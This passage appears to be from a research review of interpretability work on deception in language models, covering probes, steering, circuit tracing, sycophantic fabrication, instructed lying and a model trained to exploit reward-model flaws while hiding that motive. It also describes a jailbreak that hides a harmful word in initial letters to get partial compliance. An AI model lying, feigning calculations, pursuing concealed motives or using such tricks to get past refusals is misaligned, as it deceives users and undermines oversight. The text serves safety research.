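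Al Zami and colleagues instead matched the words of the reply, using 78 lies and 112 honest cases in which Llama 3.3 70B replied exactly "I do not know the answer". Directions they had derived from honest and deceptive role-play scored at most 0.721 on these cases, no better than the best random directions, which scored up to 0.733. The role-play directions had mostly detected the wording of a denial in this test.

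The researchers then looked for a direction representing knowing the answer. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and inserted the same denial after each. The difference in means between the two groups separated the identical replies with an AUC of 0.793. On Mistral, this direction scored 0.840, against 0.755 for the best random directions. It beat random directions only narrowly on Qwen and failed on Gemma, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies.

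Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding a part of deception independently. A false denial combines knowing something with saying that one doesn't, and the researchers found a candidate for the knowing without using any of the model's lies. However, the identical replies followed different questions, so the direction may partly track the kind of question. It is also not a general lie detector. Adding it to a role-play direction improved transfer on Mistral and Qwen, made no clear difference on Llama and reduced transfer on Gemma.

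### Shared part, separate kinds or wording

The experiments are consistent with three interpretations. Forms of deception may share a component that models represent, with each form adding components of its own. They may instead be separate kinds whose mechanisms happen to overlap. Or the probes may respond mainly to the wording of instructions and replies, in which case their successes and failures are weak evidence of how models represent deception.

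Wording and obedience can account for many of the results from probes trained on instructions, including the strong influence of the prompts, the scores far below 0.5 and the poor performance on spontaneous deception. They don't explain why von Klinski and colleagues' probe still worked after the prompts had been matched, or why the knowledge direction separated identical replies in at least two models.

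Ying and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the forms of deception also share a common part. They trained probes on statements that were true or false by definition, as facts about the world, by logic or within a story, and on descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. Probes trained on one of these types usually worked on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer for the user's. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on every one. After removing the directions that worked generally, the researchers could still find directions that worked for only one type.

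Ying and colleagues conclude that both general and specific directions exist. But a direction that detects every type of deception may not represent anything the types share. Suppose three kinds of lie have separate signals, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and honest replies are at (0, 0, 0). The sum of the three signals, (1, 1, 1), is a direction that gives every lie a score of 1 and every honest reply a score of 0, even though the three kinds have nothing in common. It would miss a fourth kind with a signal of its own. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction could be such a sum.

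The number of kinds may also depend on training. Probes for the other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in Llama 70B before its chat training and 0.62 after it. Chat training seems to have made the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

The evidence favours a limited version of the shared-part reading. Many false statements seem to share a signal that they conflict with what the model otherwise treats as true, but sycophantic lies share less of it, and none of these studies shows a common intention to deceive. An experiment to separate the three readings would combine the best features of these studies.

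Researchers would collect several kinds of deception, such as fabrication for a reward, false denial and sycophantic agreement. They would pair each deceptive reply with an honest one in the same words. For example, "The car has no known faults" is honest if the mechanic's report is clean and a lie if it lists a fault. Obedience would be equally common among the deceptive and honest replies. They would then train a probe on all the kinds of deception except one and test it on the kind they left out. They would also remove the probe's direction while the model replied to new prompts of the left-out kind.

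| Reading | Score on the kind left out | Effect of removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part plus specific parts | Well above 0.5 for every kind | Less deception of every kind |
| Separate kinds that overlap | High for some kinds, near 0.5 for others | Less deception only where kinds overlap |
| Probes that track wording | Near 0.5 for every kind | Little change |

If the score were high but the removal had no effect, the result would be hard to interpret, as in other removal experiments. The most informative kind of deception to leave out would be misleading someone with true statements, because a direction for trying to create a false belief should detect it, while a direction for contradicting one's own beliefs should miss it. Shi and colleagues found few benchmarks that cover this kind, so researchers would probably have to write most of the examples themselves.

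## What steering and circuit tracing show about parts

A probe could detect every kind of deception even if the model's lies did not depend on what the probe detects. Steering can test for this dependence in one direction or a few at a time. Circuit tracing follows the connections through which some features activate others, as Olah and colleagues did when they followed the weights from wheel and window detectors to a car detector.

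### Four properties of steering evidence

A report that steering "worked" can mean any of four things:

| Property | What the researcher does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Adds the direction | The behaviour appears |
| Necessity | Removes the direction | The behaviour stops |
| Selectivity | Adds or removes the direction | Other behaviours stay the same |
| Additivity | Adds two directions at once | The effect is the sum of their separate effects |

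Sufficiency in this sense is the easiest to show and the least informative, since something that can produce a behavior may not be what usually produces it. Pushing a car makes it move, but most moving cars aren't being pushed. Barez and colleagues use "sufficiency" for a stricter test.

Showing that a part is necessary for a behaviour is more informative than showing that it is sufficient, because necessity concerns behaviour that the model produces by itself. The test must also show that removing the part leaves other abilities largely intact, since damaging a model badly enough will also stop it from lying.

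Two candidate parts are additive if their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. Percentages can't exceed 100, so researchers often measure these effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a model lies half the time, which is a log-odds of 0. If one direction alone raises this to 1 (73 per cent) and another alone raises it to 2 (88 per cent), additive effects would raise it to 3 (95 per cent) when both are applied.

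The effects of the parts of a healthy diet should add up, but those of the parts of a square should not, because a square requires all of its parts. If deception requires two parts and a model has neither active, adding one should have no effect and adding both should have a large effect. A failure of additivity can therefore be evidence for parts, provided the rule for how they combine predicts that particular failure.

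### Steering one property and changing others

Most steering experiments test one concept at a time, which makes it hard to judge whether steering changes only that concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used grammar rules to generate sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, in the present tense, positive and about science. The rules let the researchers vary each property independently or control how often two occurred together.

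In several types of sparse autoencoder trained on activations from two small models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, most latents tracked only one property. But each property was spread over many latents, and a probe needed at least ten of them before adding more made little difference.

The researchers then steered with the most influential latent for each property, setting it to five times its highest normal value. They measured the effects with probes on the model's last layer. The intended property moved in the right direction, but many unrelated ones moved too. The researchers scored selectivity by dividing the effect on the intended property by the total effect on all the unrelated ones. Of the 12 average scores they report, 11 were between 0.25 and 0.33, so the side effects added up to three to four times the intended effect. Each side effect may still have been smaller than the intended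 one, because the total covers several properties.

Tense is not a part of sentiment, so a shared part can't easily explain these side effects. They also occurred when the properties varied independently in the training sentences, so correlations between properties in that data don't fully explain them.

The effects nevertheless added up almost perfectly. If steering towards science raised the log-odds of positive sentiment by 0.5, and steering towards positive sentiment raised them by 2, doing both raised them by about 2.5. In every test, the sum of the separate effects accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variation in the joint effect. Mueller and colleagues conclude that two latents can act on separate parts of the activation space and still influence the same behaviour.

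Their sentences are much simpler than real conversations, and a probe's reading does not show a change in what the model writes. But separate directions for a speaker's belief and aim would face the same problem, because removing the aim might also disturb the belief. Researchers would have to measure both to know which change had stopped a lie.

### Detecting a state without controlling it

A direction can also identify a state perfectly but have little useful effect on behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time, even though a probe could separate the invented names from real ones with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards.

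The difference-in-means direction separated invented names from real ones perfectly, but adding it made the model invent more answers. One sparse autoencoder latent was active for 88 per cent of the invented names and none of the real ones. Multiplying its score by up to 50 did not change how often the model declined to answer, and neither did switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished the two groups.

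The researchers had more success with a direction built from the model's output vocabulary. They took words that tend to open a cautious reply, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted words that tend to open a confident one, such as "The". Adding this direction reduced invented answers from about 70 to about 40 per cent. Its cosine similarity with a refusal direction built in a similar way was only 0.12.

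Galeone and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that this similarity predicts which directions can steer a model. The corresponding similarity in a small Llama model was 0.20, and that model declined every question about an invented name. Two directions that each detected invented names almost perfectly were nearly perpendicular to each other, so there is no single detection direction to use in the comparison.

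Steering with a mixture of the cautious direction and the refusal direction raised the refusal rate on harder questions, such as who signed a treaty that never existed, from 13 per cent without steering to 60 per cent. This shows that steering can help, but the benefit of mixing is uncertain. In an earlier test on 20 easier questions, the mixture produced 18 refusals and the unmixed direction produced 17.

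For some behaviours, the same direction can be used to detect the behaviour and to change it. When Gemma writes structured data, it normally surrounds the data with marks that make a website display it as code. A single direction detected this habit and, when added at sufficient strength, eliminated it. Deception could work the same way, or the direction that detects it could have no effect on it. For example, a model might accurately represent that a buyer is mistaken, but in a form that its reply to the buyer doesn't use. That representation would pass the independence test for a part and fail the removal test.

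### Replacing China with Nigeria

The best demonstration that a model combines parts in a predictable way comes from simple facts. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, studied how Gemma 2 2B answers questions such as "What is the capital of China?" They looked for groups of latents, since one latent rarely covers a whole concept:

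1. They ran a prompt and recorded the most active latents in every layer.
2. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their scores rose and fell together over the prompt, with a correlation above 0.9.
3. They discarded latents that are active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, because these are too general to stand for a country or a type of fact.
4. They switched off each remaining group of linked latents and kept those with a large effect on the answer.

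This produced separate groups for countries, such as China and Nigeria, and for types of fact, such as capital and language. Each country's group was largely the same whichever type of fact was asked about. To replace one country or type of fact with another, the researchers switched off the group for the original and amplified the group for the replacement.

| Question | Swap | Most likely answer |
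|---|---|---|
| China's language | Nigeria for China | English (71%) |
| China's language | Capital for language | Beijing (96%) |
| China's currency | Nigeria for China, capital for currency | Abuja (70%) |
| China's currency | Nigeria for China, language for currency | English (96%) |

The last two rows are the most impressive because the prompt mentions neither Nigeria nor the type of fact the model gives. The researchers also tried translating English words into three languages and changing verb forms, for example to the past tense. The table shows how often each swap gave the predicted answer.

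| Task | Country or word swapped | Type of fact or operation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two swaps for country facts were independent, both should succeed in about 89 per cent of cases (0.96 × 0.93). The observed rate was 90 per cent, which suggests that the swaps hardly interfere with each other. For translation, the same calculation gives 74 per cent, but the observed rate was lower, which suggests some interference. The results for verbs are poor. When the researchers tried to get the capitalised form of "include" from a question about the opposite of "break", the model answered "Exclude", which mixes the old operation with the new one.

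Deng and colleagues repeated the country experiment with only the most influential latent for each element, and the double swap worked in 75 per cent of cases. After they removed the groups for one country and fact, the model still answered nearly all questions about other countries and facts correctly, and its translation accuracy fell only from 100 to 93 per cent.

The researchers chose some of the groups by hand, partly by looking for those whose removal had a sensible effect, which made success more likely, although they used differently worded prompts for the swaps. The tasks are small, with only ten countries, and the model is far simpler than a current chatbot. Even so, this experiment does better than the car detector on the four tests for parts.

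### The equivalent experiment for deception

Swapping countries, like swapping Ann and Bob, reveals the parts of a thought rather than of a concept. To find parts of deception, researchers would have to swap something like the speaker's belief or aim.

Suppose a model sells used cars. Researchers could look for a belief group in summaries of mechanics' reports, some of which list a fault. They could look for an aim group in sales conversations about products without faults, where the model tries either to reassure the customer or to give a full account. Neither set of texts would contain a lie. They would then apply both groups while the model writes two messages, one to the buyer and one to the workshop.

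| Belief about the car | Aim towards the buyer | Message to the buyer | Message to the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Inform | Mentions the fault | Requests a repair |
| Faulty | Reassure | Denies the fault | Requests a repair |
| Sound | Inform | Reports no fault | Requests nothing |
| Sound | Reassure | Reports no fault | Requests nothing |

The second message is necessary because a lie and an honest reassurance can use the same words. If the aim group merely made the model more positive, the model would also play down the fault to the workshop. If combining two groups from honest text produced the second row, that would be strong evidence that the model builds at least this kind of lie from reusable parts.

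### Tracing reasoning that starts from the user's answer

Circuit tracing can reveal the steps between such parts without researchers having to guess them first. Anthropic's best-known work of this kind, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers replaced the model's neurons with a transcoder that had 30 million features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a layer's neurons will output instead of copying an activation. The result was a more readable replacement model.

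For each prompt, the researchers then drew an attribution graph, which shows the active features and has an arrow wherever one feature contributed to another. They removed unimportant features and grouped similar ones by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they checked its predictions by suppressing or activating the same features in Claude itself. For example, when Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento.

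One of the prompts concerned a form of sycophancy. The user asked Claude to solve a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and said that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate this cosine in its head, but wrote that it was 0.8. The graph shows where this number came from:

1. The user's answer activated features for 4.
2. The problem and Claude's own words about the next step activated features for 5.
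3. These features together activated others that represent dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.
4. Those features made Claude more likely to write the digit 8.

Multiplying 0.8 by 5 then gave the user's answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division made Claude less likely to give 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude changed its working to match. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it got the right result whatever the user suggested. When Claude had to find the cosine without a suggestion, it claimed to have used a calculator, but the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

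This case is the clearest example so far of an abstract behaviour made of ordinary parts. Features for small numbers and for division are useful in many honest calculations, and the dishonesty lies in using them to justify an answer instead of finding one. No feature in the graph represents pleasing the user. But the method takes as given which earlier words Claude's attention heads read from, so it can't explain why Claude used the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues say that a sycophancy feature might be involved at that point.

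The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found in other models could fill the gap because they carry a user's stated answer to the place where the model chooses its own. They scored low on standard measures of copying repeated text, so they are probably not just part of a general copying mechanism. Nobody has yet traced both the attention heads and the arithmetic in one model.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

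### Harmful requests and hidden motives

The same study found that Claude has features that respond to harmful requests in general. The researchers traced the transcoder's weights backward and found that many features for specific dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, feed into these general features. The specific features therefore represent kinds of harm and also act as parts of the general response. They are active mostly in ordinary text, while the general features are active mostly in conversations with a user. The researchers suggest that the model first learns about many separate dangers and that chat training then connects them to a shared response.

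The specific dangers are kinds of harm rather than parts of it, since any one of them is enough to make something harmful. But recognising a particular danger can require combining parts. For example, Claude will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not for using both together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas.

In one trick for getting around Claude's rules, the user hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of other words and asked how to make one. Claude spelled out the word and began to comply before it refused, because it had not yet combined "bomb" with "make". The features for making a bomb, which normally activate the general harm features, were not yet active when it had written the word. Activating one of them at that moment could make Claude refuse immediately, but features for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely response,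 however strongly the researchers activated them. Neither "bomb" nor "make" is therefore enough without the other to trigger refusal.

Deception could have a similar structure, in which each kind of lie needs certain parts and every kind can activate the same general feature. This would fit the mixture of general and specific directions that Ying and colleagues found. A developer who monitored only the general feature would miss a lie whose parts did not activate it.

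The study also examined a model that other researchers had given a hidden motive. They had taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and not to mention them. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. Suppressing the features related to the flaws reduced the probability of an extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. The model had never been trained to add such a verse, so it seems to have combined a general motive with information about what the reward model scores highly.

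The model had also been trained to put chocolate in recipes, and in that case most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features that led directly to "chocolate". A single model can thus have both a general motive and a reflex that produces the same sort of behaviour. This supports Smith and colleagues' distinction between tactical and conditioned deception. The graphs explain how the model acted on its motive, but not how it concealed the motive when asked about it.

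### Circuits for lies and secrets

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B lies when a prompt tells it to. Chat models process a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the start of the reply. When the model had to lie about the capital of Australia, its middle layers were already producing candidates such as Sydney and Melbourne at these tokens. By blocking connections one group at a time, the researchers found the following sequence:

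1. Around layer 10, the formatting tokens collect the subject of the question.
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they collect the instruction to lie.
3. Around layer 13, the last token before the reply reads the combined result.

Blocking any of these steps made the model less able to lie. The subject and the instruction enter the circuit separately, so it has parts in much the same sense as the circuit for the country questions. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate at which the model gives wrong answers by mistake.

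However, we would expect a similar circuit for any instruction. To follow an order to answer in French, for example, the model also has to combine the order with the subject of the question somewhere. Huan and colleagues found that the model does not use the formatting tokens in this way when it tells the truth, but a truthful answer needs no special instruction, so a better comparison would be with other instructions that change the answer, such as an instruction to name the country's largest city.

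Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used attribution graphs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each of their 100 prompts contained a secret word, an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user's request for it. The researchers traced the graphs' connections from words like "hidden" and "confidential" to the reply, and collected 112 features that could change whether the model revealed the secret. Among the ten most common of these, the features for secrets and for obscuring information had far more outgoing connections than the other eight.

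Steering against the ten most common features made the model reveal every secret it had previously kept. Steering towards them made it keep only 21 per cent of the secrets it had previously revealed, and also made it reveal half of those it had kept.

The experiment does not show that these features are necessary for deception. Lim and colleagues subtracted five times each feature's normal value, so a feature with a normal value of 2 went to −8, reversing it rather than removing it. Steering the other way raised it to 12, which may simply have disrupted the model. The researchers also define deception as withholding information on instruction, but an assistant that says "I can't tell you that" withholds information without deceiving anyone. The result is better evidence about how the model follows an instruction to keep a secret than about deception.

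Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for attention heads involved in both sycophancy and the handling of false statements. Pandey ranked heads by how differently they responded to users' right and wrong opinions, and again by how differently they responded to true and false statements with no user involved. In 12 models, 40 to 87 per cent of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that the model registers the user's error and agrees anyway.

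The overlap is convincing, but the heads seem to help the model resist a mistaken user, so they can't be what makes it agree. It is also strange that a model could lose its signal that a statement is wrong and still judge statements equally well. It may have another copy of the signal, or the heads may carry something narrower, such as a tendency to object. The same heads were active when the model agreed with matters of opinion, but they wrote a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors, so two behaviours that use the same head can still have different parts.

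Chen and colleagues think that Pandey's error heads probably reflect truthfulness and not the user's opinion, which would make them a separate component from the opinion heads. Researchers could test this by silencing both sets in one model. Without the opinion heads, the model should lack information about which answer the user wants, so silencing the error heads as well should no longer make it agree. If the two sets instead contributed separately to a general tendency to agree, the effects of silencing them should partly cancel out.

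The strongest evidence about lies that models weren't asked to tell comes from Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*. They tested four reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer, in five situations that reward deception, including a card game, a used-car sale and a job-offer negotiation. To find where a model decided to deceive, they cut its reasoning off after a given sentence and let it continue 50 times. If 10 of the 50 continuations were deceptive before a sentence and 35 were deceptive after it, that sentence raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.7. They counted any rise above 0.3 as a commitment to deceive. Depending on the model, between 16 and 58 per cent of deceptive cases contained such a commitment, on average somewhat past the middle of the reasoning.

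The words that signalled a commitment to deceive in one situation predicted it poorly in the others, but changes in where the model directed its attention predicted it more reliably. Small sets of attention heads, less than 10 per cent of the total, influenced the decision. Altering the heads chosen in one situation reduced commitments to deceive in the others, as we would expect if different forms of deception share a mechanism.

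But that mechanism might not be specific to deception. Heads that help a model settle on any plan would pass the same test, so it is as important to measure their effect on honest decisions as their effect on lies. Some of the cases may not be deception. In one situation, a guide earns more if an explorer takes longer to leave a maze, and every recommended move off the shortest route counts as deceptive. A small model could easily recommend such a move because it has misread the map.
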